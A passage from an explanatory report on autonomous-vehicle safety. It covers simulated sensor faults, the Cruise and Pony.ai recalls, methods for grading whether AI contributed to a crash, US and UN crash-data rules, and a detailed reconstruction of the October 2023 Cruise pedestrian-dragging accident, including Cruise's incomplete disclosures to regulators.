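| Sees a vehicle that is not there | 2.2 times |
| Receives information late | 1.8 times |
| Misjudges vehicles' distance from the intersection | No statistically significant change |

Overall, the faults raised the share of runs with a collision from a little over 1 per cent to about 4 per cent. They also cut the average closest distance between the cars from 8.6 to 7.0 metres. The delays lasted only about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds, but a car travelling at the simulation's top speed of 54 km/h covers almost 9 metres in 0.6 seconds.

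The ranking applies to one intersection and a deliberately simple controller. Phantom objects might be much more dangerous on a motorway, where one could cause hard braking in front of a truck. A developer should therefore repeat the experiment with its own software and include the situations from its hazard analysis.

### Two recalls and the tests that could have prevented them

A Cruise robotaxi hit an articulated bus at about 10 mph on 23 March 2023, and nobody was hurt. Cruise recalled 300 vehicles and wrote in its notice that the fault was inaccurate prediction of how articulated vehicles, such as buses and tractor-trailers, move. Kyle Vogt, then the company's chief executive, said the rear section of the bus had blocked the car's view of the front section. The software kept reacting to the front section's predicted path while the rear section was slowing down directly ahead.

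A simulation like the one at Mcity would probably have missed this, because it gives the software the bus's true position instead of making it estimate that position from sensor data. A simulator that generated realistic sensor data could have caught it, but only if it included buses that bend in the middle. The simplest test would have been on a closed course, with a real articulated bus pulling out in front of the car and braking. Cruise could also have searched its recordings from years of driving in San Francisco for moments when the software's estimated position of a bus's rear end didn't match the lidar data. Articulated buses are a normal part of the city's traffic, so a list of vehicles in the operational design domain should have prompted both checks.

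The Pony.ai crash had a different kind of cause. On 28 October 2021, one of the company's driverless test cars turned right in Fremont, California, and hit a centre divider and a traffic sign. Nobody was hurt, and no other vehicle was involved. Pony.ai said in its recall notice, which covered three vehicles, that in very rare circumstances a diagnostic check in the planning software could wrongly report a mismatch in the car's location. This false alarm shut down the automated driving system, and the car crashed less than 2.5 seconds later.

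More supervised driving might have produced the false alarm, but it could easily have hidden the danger. When the car shuts down, a person at the wheel routinely takes over, and the records show one more disengagement. In a driverless car, nobody can finish the turn. The right test here was fault injection, in which engineers could have triggered every diagnostic alarm at each stage of a turn, first in simulation and then on a closed course, and checked that the car still came to a controlled stop. They would not have needed to know what might set off the alarm. An analyst reviewing any move from supervised to driverless operation should ask for this test and for a list of past disengagements showing what the car would have done alone.

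### How much simulation can replace road testing

There are strong practical reasons to use simulation. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" and need other methods, including simulation, to supplement road tests. The Mcity laps took 936 hours to run. At Autoware's estimated crash rate, supervised road tests of the same software would have endangered other people every few hundred miles. A company can also repeat thousands of simulated scenarios after each update, which it could not do on the road.

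The main objection to simulation is that simulators depend on their builders' assumptions. Cummings therefore trusts only real-world testing to expose latent failure modes reliably. In the 2021 article, Cummings describes a driverless shuttle that stopped behind a tractor-trailer. The truck's driver backed up slowly and expected the shuttle to do the same, as a human driver would, but the shuttle could not reverse and the two collided. A simulator could not reproduce this accident if its builders had not programmed trucks to back up.

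Liu and colleagues agree that the gap between simulation and reality remains a major challenge. They trace it to unrealistic sensor data and to simulated people who do not behave realistically over long periods. They expect generative models of the world to help with both problems, although these models will need checking too. Their simulator produced a human crash rate of 2.93 per million miles, close to the 3.00 in the real data, but they had no real data to compare with its traffic density, speeds or waiting times.

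Once a company has shown that its simulator reproduces a known hazard, it can use simulation for most of the repeated tests, such as trying the hazard at many speeds and distances. To judge how much road testing it still needs, the company can check whether its earlier simulations had already revealed each hazard it finds on the road. If they had revealed 30 of the last 40 but missed the other 10, the company should keep testing the conditions that produced those 10 on the road under supervision until the simulator can reproduce them.

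## Tracing whether AI contributed to an accident

In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, the driver assistance software that Rubaiyat and colleagues had tested in a simulator. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the five crashes, all into stopped vehicles, killed three people and injured 11. An open investigation does not establish that the software contributed to any of the crashes.

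A finding of AI contribution means that an AI component's output, or lack of output, helped cause an accident or made it worse. To reach this finding, the analyst establishes which systems were engaged, reconstructs what they did, works out whether a different output would have changed the result, and tests other possible causes. The analyst then looks for latent conditions and, finally, grades the finding.

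### What was engaged, and until when

The analyst lists every AI component that could have affected the accident and notes when each was on. A car may have an automated driving system, separate emergency braking and a driver monitor. A component that was off can also matter, as the Volvo's own emergency braking did in the Tempe crash.

A driver-assistance system's status at the moment of impact can be misleading, because the system may have switched off just before. In Key Largo, Autopilot switched itself off 1.65 seconds before the crash. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, cites a NHTSA investigation that found many crashes in which driver assistance handed control back less than a second before impact. The analyst needs to know whether the system or the driver was in control at the last moment when braking or steering could still have helped, and for some seconds before that.

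A failed attempt to engage an AI system also counts as a contribution by AI, as in the TuSimple crash. When an accident has several stages, investigators need to determine whether AI contributed to each one, as with the Cruise accident of October 2023, in which the car pulled over after the first impact.

### What the system sensed, predicted and commanded

In a hypothetical case, a robotaxi travelling at 17 metres per second (61 km/h) hits a pedestrian at night. The analyst sorts the records by time.

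| Time before impact | Distance | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 40 m | Lidar readings include the pedestrian, but the software's object list does not |
| 1.3 s | 20 m | Software lists a pedestrian, predicts that she will be in the car's path and commands full braking |
| 0.8 s | 11.5 m | Brakes take effect |
| 0 s | 0 m | Car hits her at 11 metres per second |

Prediction, planning and control all worked once the pedestrian was on the list, so the suspect output is the empty list between 40 and 20 metres. To call it an error, the analyst must show that she was detectable at 40 metres. Engineers can run other detectors on the same recording or restage the scene, as police did in Tempe. They can also ask people to look for her in the lidar data, but anyone who knows about the crash will find her more easily. To make the test fairer, engineers can mix the recording with others,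 some without a pedestrian, and not tell the reviewers which is which.

Records from different devices may also show different times for the same event. At 17 metres per second, a clock error of half a second misplaces the car by 8.5 metres. Analysts can align the records using an event that appears in all of them, such as the jolt of the impact.

### Whether a different output would have helped

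The analyst now changes the suspect output and leaves everything else alone. If the brakes take effect after 0.5 seconds and slow the car by 7 metres per second squared, it needs

17 × 0.5 + 17² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 29 metres

to stop. Had the software recognised the pedestrian at 40 metres, the car would have stopped about 11 metres short of her. Because it recognised her at 20 metres, the car covered 8.5 metres before the brakes took effect and had 11.5 metres left, so it hit her at

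√(17² − 2 × 7 × 11.5) ≈ 11 metres per second,

or about 41 km/h. Late recognition was therefore necessary to the collision.

That conclusion depends on the assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Changed assumption | Impact speed with recognition at 20 m | Impact speed with recognition as soon as she is detectable | Effect of late recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 m/s | No impact | Necessary to the collision |
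| Wet road, braking at 4 m/s² | 14 m/s | 6 m/s | Made it worse |
| Detectable only at 25 m | 11 m/s | 8 m/s | Made it worse |
| Car travelling at 13 m/s | No impact | No impact | None |

The original finding holds as long as the car could brake at 4.6 metres per second squared or more, so a friction test on that stretch of road would be worthwhile. In the last row, the car is travelling at 13 metres per second (47 km/h) and stops in time even with late recognition, so its actual speed was also a necessary cause of the collision, along with the late recognition.

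The table also treats the pedestrian as standing still. On the wet road, early braking would have delayed the car's arrival by about 0.8 seconds. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second would have covered 1.1 metres in that time and might have got out of the car's path.

Engineers should check the calculation by replaying the recording with the corrected object list. If the planner has a rule like Uber's one-second wait, the car will travel another 17 metres before braking and still hit her. The analyst would then have to report two faults, and correcting either one alone would not have prevented the collision.

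### Other causes

Some causes of accidents are unrelated to AI. Khan and colleagues describe a study of 1,183 US crash reports from the early 1990s, in which slippery roads were the primary cause of about 8 per cent of crashes and vehicle defects of about 3 per cent. Driver error and impairment accounted for nearly all the rest. In a vehicle with AI, the analyst checks the brakes, tyres, road surface, visibility and other road users, and whether a person overrode the software, as McGee did by pressing the accelerator.

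Finding another cause does not rule out the AI. If the robotaxi's brakes had also failed completely, correcting the recognition alone would have changed nothing, and an analyst who tested one cause at a time might conclude that the software did not contribute. Correcting the brakes alone would still have left a collision at 11 metres per second. Only correcting both would have prevented the collision, so the analyst has to test the causes in combination.

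### From the output to the four layers

Late recognition results from earlier decisions. In the invented case, the designers may have set too high a confidence threshold for pedestrians at night. A workshop may have left the lidar misaligned, or the test team may never have tested the system with a pedestrian in dark clothing beyond 30 metres. Managers may have raised the fleet's top speed from 13 to 17 metres per second without asking for new tests, which reveals a responsibility gap if nobody had the job of asking.

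Each link needs its own test. For example, engineers can lower the threshold and replay the recording. If the software still recognises the pedestrian only at 20 metres, the threshold did not cause the late recognition, though it may still have been unwise. A bad practice that made no difference to this accident should still be corrected, but the analyst should list it separately. The evidence for these links is often weaker than the evidence for the output, so the analyst should grade the two separately.

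### Grading the finding

The analyst grades the contribution to the collision and the contribution to its severity separately. The examples below concern the collision.

| Grade | When to use it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Records show the faulty output, and no plausible assumption changes the answer | Lidar data and a friction test support the original figures |
| Probable | The evidence favours a contribution, but a plausible assumption would overturn it | Nobody tested the road, though witnesses remember it as dry |
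| Possible | A contribution fits the evidence no better than another explanation does | Poor video leaves open whether she stepped out from behind a van |
| Excluded | The output was right, or correcting it would have changed nothing | She stepped out 8 metres ahead, too close for the brakes to take effect |
| Undeterminable | The necessary records are missing | The crash destroyed the logs, and no camera filmed the road |

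"Probable" here expresses a degree of confidence, whereas the NTSB calls its official finding the "probable cause" even when the evidence is overwhelming. The public evidence supports a grade of "possible" for an AI contribution to the openpilot crashes. Logs could raise or lower that grade, and a good report specifies which record would change it.

### Where the evidence comes from

| Evidence | What it can show | Common gap |
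|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, braking and throttle just before a crash | Whether a person or the software applied the brakes |
| Driving-system logs | Engagement, object lists, forecasts, plans and commands | The company holds them, along with the tools to read them |
| Video | What was visible and what the driver was doing | Glare, darkness and anything outside the frame |
| Remote assistance records | Each question, answer and delay | The picture the assistant actually saw |
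| Software version records | Which models, maps and rules were running | An old version that nobody can run any more |
| Crash reports to regulators | Basic facts and whether automation was engaged | Details that the company did not know when it reported |

US rules have required event data recorders to keep only five seconds of data, at two readings a second. A car moving at 17 metres per second travels 8.5 metres between readings. A new standard requires 20 seconds of data at ten readings a second, which cuts that distance to 1.7 metres. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) explains that five seconds was often too short to capture the critical manoeuvres at intersections or when a car left the road.

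Carmakers were due to comply with the standard from September 2027, but NHTSA has delayed the start by a year and will phase it in until September 2031, with longer for small manufacturers. The industry argued that recorders need more memory, and more reserve power to save the data if a crash cuts the electricity supply. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied that the changes were minor and the delay unnecessary. The standard applies only to vehicles that have a recorder, but Advocates said more than 99 per cent do. A group from the engineering body IEEE wanted NHTSA to adopt a standard for recorders that distinguish human from machine operation. Such recorders would be more useful for tracing whether AI contributed to an accident than extra seconds of speed and braking data.

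### The US crash-reporting order

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires named companies to report crashes on public roads if an automated driving system or Level 2 driver assistance was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. "Engaged" includes an attempt to switch the system on, even if the system rejected it, so the order covers a crash like TuSimple's. The 30 seconds allow for the handover between human and machine, and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the system is driving.

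A company must report a crash within five days of learning that it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies to crashes after which a vehicle needed towing. Companies report less serious crashes involving these systems monthly. Failing to report can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day.

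The current version took effect on 16 June 2025 and eased several requirements. The most urgent reports are no longer due within a day. Companies no longer have to file a report for months without crashes, update reports when they have nothing new, or duplicate another company's report. Minor crashes involving automated driving systems are subject to a $1,000 damage threshold, but a company must still report a crash below it if its vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

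If a robotaxi brakes for an object that isn't there and another car gently bumps it from behind, the company may not have to report the crash to NHTSA. The agency accepts that automation can contribute to a crash while the vehicle is stationary, but considers minor bumps less likely to lead to useful findings. That is reasonable for an agency that expects more than 9,000 reports a year, but a hazard analyst will have to get records of such cases from the company.

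In May 2026 the agency decided to keep the order unchanged and now plans to make it a permanent regulation. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early warning and rejects calls to verify each report independently because that would delay the warning. The agency instead compares the reports with police records, complaints and news stories.

A report therefore shows that automation was engaged around the time of a crash, and investigators have to determine whether it contributed. In May 2026 NHTSA began examining 16 crashes of vehicles with an automated driving system from the company Avride, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, Avride recalled 223 vehicles in August because earlier versions of the software could change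 lanes without yielding. The recall makes an AI contribution probable in crashes that involved such a lane change. It provides little evidence about the others, such as those in which Avride's vehicles hit stationary objects.

### Recording rules under the UN regulation

The UN regulation on automated driving systems adopted in June 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as number 185, deals more directly with what the software did. Drafts summarised by GlobalAutoRegs require a data storage system that logs when a driving feature was switched on or off, when the vehicle left its operational design domain, and when it began a fallback response. A collision triggers more detailed recording of the vehicle's movement and sensor information. One proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would have required images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after. In Tempe, that would have covered the whole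 period from the software's first detection of Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact, to the collision.

Access to the data is less settled. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafters were still planning guidance in May 2026 on what "readily accessible" means. The suppliers' association CLEPA also warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive retention would needlessly raise cloud storage costs. Although cost is a fair reason to limit routine recording, it is a weak reason to discard data from the seconds around a collision.

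The draft of a companion UN technical regulation, as described by the law firm Sidley, requires a system to tell its user immediately whether an attempt to activate it has succeeded. The draft also says the system's driving must not cause a collision, but it sets no numerical performance standards, so an investigator will not find a figure there for how far away a car should recognise a pedestrian.

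### What investigators often cannot obtain

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the written account of what happened. Outside analysts need these parts most. NHTSA can see them, but the law may bar it from sharing them, even with state governments.

Evidence on driver assistance is even patchier. Most cars with these systems belong to private owners, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that some of the cars record little about the automation and send little or nothing to the manufacturer. The manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner mentions it. A company whose cars transmit detailed data may therefore report more crashes than a competitor because it knows about more of them. The order also does not require a company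 to investigate further after its first report.

Even complete logs may not explain a learned model's output. They contain the model's inputs and outputs, and perhaps the millions of intermediate numbers, but engineers can interpret few of those numbers. Suppose the robotaxi's software recognises the pedestrian earlier when engineers lighten her coat in the recording, and also when they remove the bicycle she is pushing. These results don't show what the model had learned about coats or bicycles. Retraining it with more pictures of dark coats might fix the fault without explaining why the software recognised her late.

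The analyst can still establish that AI contributed to the accident without knowing why its output was wrong, given evidence that it was wrong and that a correct output would have helped. The stopping-distance calculation works whatever the reason for the late recognition. The unknown reason matters more for the repair, because engineers who cannot explain a fault will find it hard to show that they have removed it. The analyst should record such a case as "contribution established, internal reason undeterminable".

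### How incident databases infer causes

Researchers without access to logs work from public reports. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, had collected more than 1,200 incidents and near misses of all kinds by October 2025, mostly from journalism. *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, by Pittaras and McGregor, describes a way to infer technical causes from these reports. An annotator first records the system's goal, such as driving a car, which is nearly always known. The annotator then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal, considers what technology the system probably used, and combines this information with expert knowledge to choose a likely cause of failure.

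Annotators mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain, or "potential" if they think it more likely than usual. They also link it to a passage in the reports and explain their reasoning. When experts had worked through about 12 per cent of the database, roughly half the labels were "known" and half "potential". The marks make uncertainty explicit, but the method is partly circular. If annotators blamed earlier crashes on unrepresentative training data, the next annotator will see that cause first. A "potential" label is best treated as a hypothesis, at most equivalent to "possible" in the grades above.

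CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developed a separate scheme in which two annotators classify each incident independently and others review the result. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* shows the causes they chose for about 100 incidents, sometimes more than one per incident.

| Cause within the AI system | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | It did not do what its designers or operators really intended | 45 |
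| Robustness | It became unsafe because of its surroundings or inputs | 35 |
| Assurance | Nobody could adequately monitor or control it in use | 16 |
| Unknown or unclear | | 22 |

These categories are much broader than the stages of driving software. For example, the late recognition in the invented case and a planner that could not handle ice would probably both count as robustness failures.

Hoffmann's study, also for CSET, examines the path from an AI system's deployment to the harm, which Hoffmann calls the chain of harm. An incident qualifies as AI harm only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to what happened. From more than 200 incidents, Hoffmann derived six mechanisms. Three are intentional: harmful design, misuse and attacks. The others are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a system works as intended but does damage because of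 where people have put it. A robotaxi that stops correctly but blocks a fire engine might be an example.

Hoffmann then classified a random sample of 200 incidents and linked 89, about 45 per cent, to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism. The sample covers everything from chatbots to facial recognition, journalists favour striking stories, and one incident can have several mechanisms. The figure therefore cannot be read as the share of accidents involving AI that AI failure causes, let alone the share of road accidents.

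The mechanisms are more useful to an accident investigator than the count. Hoffmann treats many driver assistance crashes as failures of human oversight, a category that includes automation complacency. An investigator who looked only for a software error in such a crash might conclude that the AI did not contribute, even though its design relied on the driver's constant attention.

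## A full analysis: the Cruise pedestrian accident of October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan Sentra hit a woman who was crossing 5th Street in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the next lane, where a Cruise robotaxi with nobody on board ran over her and stopped. The robotaxi then pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres) with her underneath it. She suffered serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

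Most of the public evidence comes from two firms that Cruise hired. The engineering firm Exponent looked for technical causes. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise had told officials. It reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides. Neither firm assessed Cruise's general safety practices, and Exponent's published report has many redactions. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the two firms' timelines and drew safety lessons from them. He advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise as favourably as possible.

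### From green light to final stop

The table combines Exponent's measurements with Koopman's timeline. Times are in seconds before (−) or after the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Time | Pedestrian and Nissan | Robotaxi | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | Pedestrian comes into view | Software begins tracking her | |
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk against the signal | Accelerates towards the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
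| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | Keeps accelerating | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane, facing oncoming traffic | Moves slightly to the right | 15 mph |
| −2.9 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | Keeps going | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | Nissan carries her forward | Tracking becomes intermittent | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | Follows about one car length behind the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
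| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | Is 6.55 metres from the point of impact | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | | Software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | | Hits her; software classifies a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | | Left front wheel runs over her | |
| 1.78 | | Stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | | Starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | | Software detects abnormal wheel movement and begins to stop | |
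| 8.8 | | Stops for good | 0 |

The speed limit was 25 mph. Police considered the Nissan's driver most at fault and also cited the pedestrian for a traffic violation.

### Tracing the first impact

The automated driving system was in control throughout, and Exponent found no hardware failure or software malfunction that could have contributed. The software tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute. About 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, its forecasts indicated a possible collision between her and the Nissan. But the planner checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, and neither was forecast to do so.

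After the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the software repeatedly lost track of her. It finally braked in response to an unidentified object in the road ahead.

Exponent calculated that the software had to command braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact to avoid hitting the pedestrian. She landed in the robotaxi's lane at that moment, so software that waited for her to land would have had no time to process what had happened. The robotaxi's software took 0.53 seconds to command braking. It could therefore have avoided the collision only by responding to earlier signs of danger.

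### The dispute over avoidability

Cruise wrote in a blog post that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent concluded more cautiously that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Koopman replies that the car had time to stop, citing Exponent's braking deadline.

The figures support Koopman. When the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the robotaxi was travelling at 7.9 metres per second and was about 23 metres from where it would later hit her. Exponent's estimate of braking time implies a deceleration of about 7 metres per second squared. If the software had needed half a second to react and the brakes another 0.2 seconds to take effect, the car would have stopped in

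7.9 × 0.7 + 7.9² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 10 metres,

about 13 metres short of her. Even at a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, it would have stopped with room to spare.

Exponent also argued that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumed that drivers take 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop, which total more than the 2.9 seconds available. But a braking car takes longer to reach a given point than one that keeps its speed. A driver who reacted in 2 seconds would have braked 0.9 seconds before the impact, just inside Exponent's deadline. Most drivers with reaction times of 2 to 3 seconds would still have been too late, so Exponent may be right about a typical driver.

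Koopman objects to the changing standard of comparison. Cruise's software relied on its forecasts enough to accelerate towards a person in a crosswalk, but Exponent then compared the software's emergency response with that of a surprised human. Companies often promote automated vehicles as having better sensors and faster reactions than people, so it is fair to ask whether the software used those advantages.

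He also criticises the acceleration. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed during the 2.6 seconds in which the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software correctly predicted that she would be gone before the car arrived. Koopman thinks the car may still have broken a California rule that drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk must slow down or take other action needed for the pedestrian's safety. The words "other action" leave room for argument, but the extra speed reduced the margin for error. If the car had stayed at 5.5 mph until she left its lane, it would have been about 4.6 metres further back. At its later speed, that distance would have given the software more than half a second to respond after she landed.

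The grade for AI contribution to the first impact is "probable". The software failed to brake when braking would have prevented the impact, but this finding assumes that it should have responded to a collision in the next lane. Anyone who rejects that assumption could reasonably conclude that the software made no error until it could no longer avoid the pedestrian. The impact also would not have happened without the Nissan driver's actions.

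The contribution to the severity of the impact is also "probable". Under the same braking assumptions, a brake command a quarter of a second earlier would have cut the impact speed from 18.6 mph to about 13 mph. The redacted tracking data might show whether the software could have recognised the pedestrian that early.

### Tracing the dragging

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car still or pulled it over, depending on the type of object, the apparent severity of the collision and the side of the car that was hit. It located the impact using its tracking data from just before contact. By then the pedestrian was so close and so low that the lidar sensors used for this task could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore calculated that she was beside the car and classified the frontal impact as a side impact.

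The software classified the collision as a side impact, which triggered a manoeuvre that moves the car to the outermost lane. If it had classified the collision as frontal, the car would have made an emergency stop. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane's edge labelled incorrectly, so the software did not accept the position as a suitable stopping place. The car began moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping.

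The loss of the pedestrian's label mattered less than it had in Tempe because Cruise's software treated every object other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a possible pedestrian when choosing its response to a collision. Exponent therefore ruled out the intermittent classification as a cause of the dragging and identified the wrong position as the problem.

There were other signs that the pedestrian was under the car. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected her legs but did not track them. At 3.8 seconds a wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. Two seconds later, the difference in the wheels' rotation triggered a stop, although the software had still not recognised a trapped person. Without that trigger, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

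Different software output would have changed the result, since Cruise reported in its recall notice that a car with the updated software would have remained stationary. A correct map might also have prevented the dragging, because the car could have completed the manoeuvre without moving. None of the other likely causes explains the movement, because the Nissan had stopped, the robotaxi had no relevant mechanical fault, and no person had told it to move.

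AI contribution to the dragging is therefore "established", and its contribution to her injuries is at least "probable". A contractor photographed a trail of blood and saw pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi finally stopped. The published reports contain no medical findings that distinguish the injuries caused by the Nissan, the robotaxi's impact and the dragging. Such findings could raise the grade for her injuries.

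### The completed four-layer table

The confidence column grades whether each latent condition contributed to the accident. "Open" means that the public evidence is insufficient to fill the cell.

| Layer and subject | Evidence | Latent condition | Confidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight: remote assistance | Staff connected when the car was already pulling over | The car could move after a collision without anyone's approval | Established | Keep the car still until a person has checked around and under it |
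| Oversight: safety management system | A public description, but no internal records | Open | Undeterminable | Open |
| Design: before the impact | Forecasts pointed to a collision in the next lane | The planner did not consider collisions between other road users | Probable | Slow down when such a collision looks likely nearby |
| Design: after the impact | The software classified a frontal impact as a side impact | The response relied on tracking that was poor close to the car | Established | Improve sensing near and under the car, and stay still when a person's position is uncertain |
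| Maintenance: map | The outermost lane's edge had the wrong label | Map error of unknown age and origin | Probable | Correct the map and look for similar errors |
| Testing: people under the vehicle | No published test from before the accident | Open | Undeterminable | Test with dummies in front of and under the car until it has finished moving |

The approval rule also needs a design tag, because engineers would have to build the wait into the software. Remote assistants connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the car had started to pull over in less than two seconds. Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to design cars that moved out of the way quickly. This is plausible, but neither commissioned report establishes it.

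He also argues that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early. A safety driver would very likely have kept the car still after it ran over the pedestrian. It is less certain that one would have prevented the first impact, given the reaction times above.

Cruise's handling of the remote assistants' observations is a separate problem, because it came too late to affect the dragging. According to Cruise's interview notes, one assistant could "see and hear the bumps" and another saw the car pulling over. Yet Cruise initially classed the accident as minor and did not interview the assistants until 10 and 12 October. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm the assistants' accounts, because one declined an interview and the other did not reply. There is also no sign that anyone working for Cruise called the emergency services, although a bystander called them within about two minutes.

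The safety management row is mostly open, even though Cruise had publicly described a safety management system. In its annual report for 2022, General Motors, Cruise's majority owner, told investors that safety would be the "gating metric" for expansion and that a safety management system would support it. To see how that system worked in practice, an analyst would need records such as the hazard log, the decision to operate without safety drivers, and the name of whoever accepted the risk of moving after a collision.

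Safety and engineering staff asked whether Cruise should ground the fleet until it had a fix. The day after the accident, chief executive Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify doing so, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". This decision came too late to have contributed to the accident, but it gives an analyst reason to find out whether Cruise had set criteria in advance for stopping the fleet.

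The maintenance records contain more about the car than about its map. Technicians had recalibrated the car's right front camera that morning and run tests to confirm that the problem was gone. Exponent reviewed 19 work orders and found no fault that contributed to the accident, so the evidence supports marking ordinary vehicle maintenance as "excluded". The map error needs a design tag because, as Koopman points out, mapping errors are inevitable and the system has to tolerate them.

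### The recall and the missing test evidence

In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 automated driving systems. The affected software dated back to October 2021, so the latent condition may have existed for two years. The update changed only the collision detection subsystem. It addressed the dragging but not the software's failure to anticipate the first impact.

Cruise had spent about three weeks searching old driving data and simulating similar situations. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven a little over 5 million miles in total by the time of the accident. The chance of at least one such collision over that distance would have been

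1 − e^(−0.05) ≈ 5 per cent

at the lower rate and 39 per cent at the higher one. The accident therefore fits the higher rate better, although one event cannot settle the matter. "Edge case" is also a poor guide to the risk in a growing business. A fleet covering 100 million miles a year would expect between one and ten of these collisions annually.

The simulations show that Cruise could study the problem once it knew what to look for, but not what it had tested beforehand. Engineers may have run tests for a person under the car and got misleading results, or they may have run no such tests. Each case would call for a different change to the testing process, but the proposed tests with dummies would be worthwhile in both.

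### What Cruise told officials

At 3:45 a.m. on 3 October, a Cruise manager posted an internal message reporting that the car had moved with the pedestrian under it. More than 100 employees knew this before the day's main meetings with regulators. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident, let it "speak for itself" and answer any questions.

| Officials | What they learned from Cruise on 3 October | When Cruise provided the full video |
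|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Staff did not mention the dragging, and connection problems interrupted the video | That afternoon |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Staff did not mention the dragging; the two sides dispute which video Cruise played | 13 October |
| CPUC | An employee did not mention the dragging in a phone call | 19 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | They saw the full video several times, asked about the movement and got confirmation | Shown at the meeting |

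Cruise also left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day written reports, although NHTSA's crash-reporting order required a description of events before, during and after the crash. It included the dragging in its 30-day report after General Motors urged it to. Quinn Emanuel criticised Cruise for letting a paralegal prepare the reports with little supervision. Koopman points out that a senior lawyer and the communications director had approved the text of the first report.

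Cruise also gave reporters misleading information. It showed them a video that ended before the dragging, and kept telling them that the car had stopped immediately after the impact even after senior communications staff knew otherwise.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. It considered concealment unlikely because Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours. However, there was some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging.

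Cruise later admitted to more than Quinn Emanuel had found. It accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The admission was part of a negotiated settlement, but it carries more weight than the conclusion of a law firm that Cruise hired and that did not interview the regulators.

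These omissions kept some regulators from understanding the hazard while the fleet was still running, though they did not cause the accident. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 11 days after receiving the full video.

### Penalties and the end of the business

Koopman argues that the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the accident itself, forced Cruise to shut down its operations. The DMV cited both Cruise's omission and doubts that the cars could respond safely to an accident involving a pedestrian. Better communication might have preserved some trust, but Cruise would still have needed to fix its software.

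Cruise paused driverless operations everywhere on 26 October 2023. Vogt resigned, and in December the company announced that it would cut its workforce by 24 per cent. In January 2024 it offered $75,000 to settle the CPUC's case. Fortune (2024) reported that the alleged cover-up could lead to a fine of $1.5 million.

NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of that size in a separate case on 30 September 2024 (Chapman, 2024, *GM's Cruise hit with fine and consent order for crash*). Cruise also had to submit regular reports and meet with the agency every quarter (Transport Topics, *Cruise Penalized Over Incomplete Reports on Robotaxi Crash*). In the settlement, Cruise stated that it had amended four earlier reports on other crashes to add missing details about its automated driving system.

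The criminal case ended in November 2024 with a $500,000 fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors could revive the charge if Cruise broke the terms. Cruise also had to set up a safety compliance programme and report on it each year.

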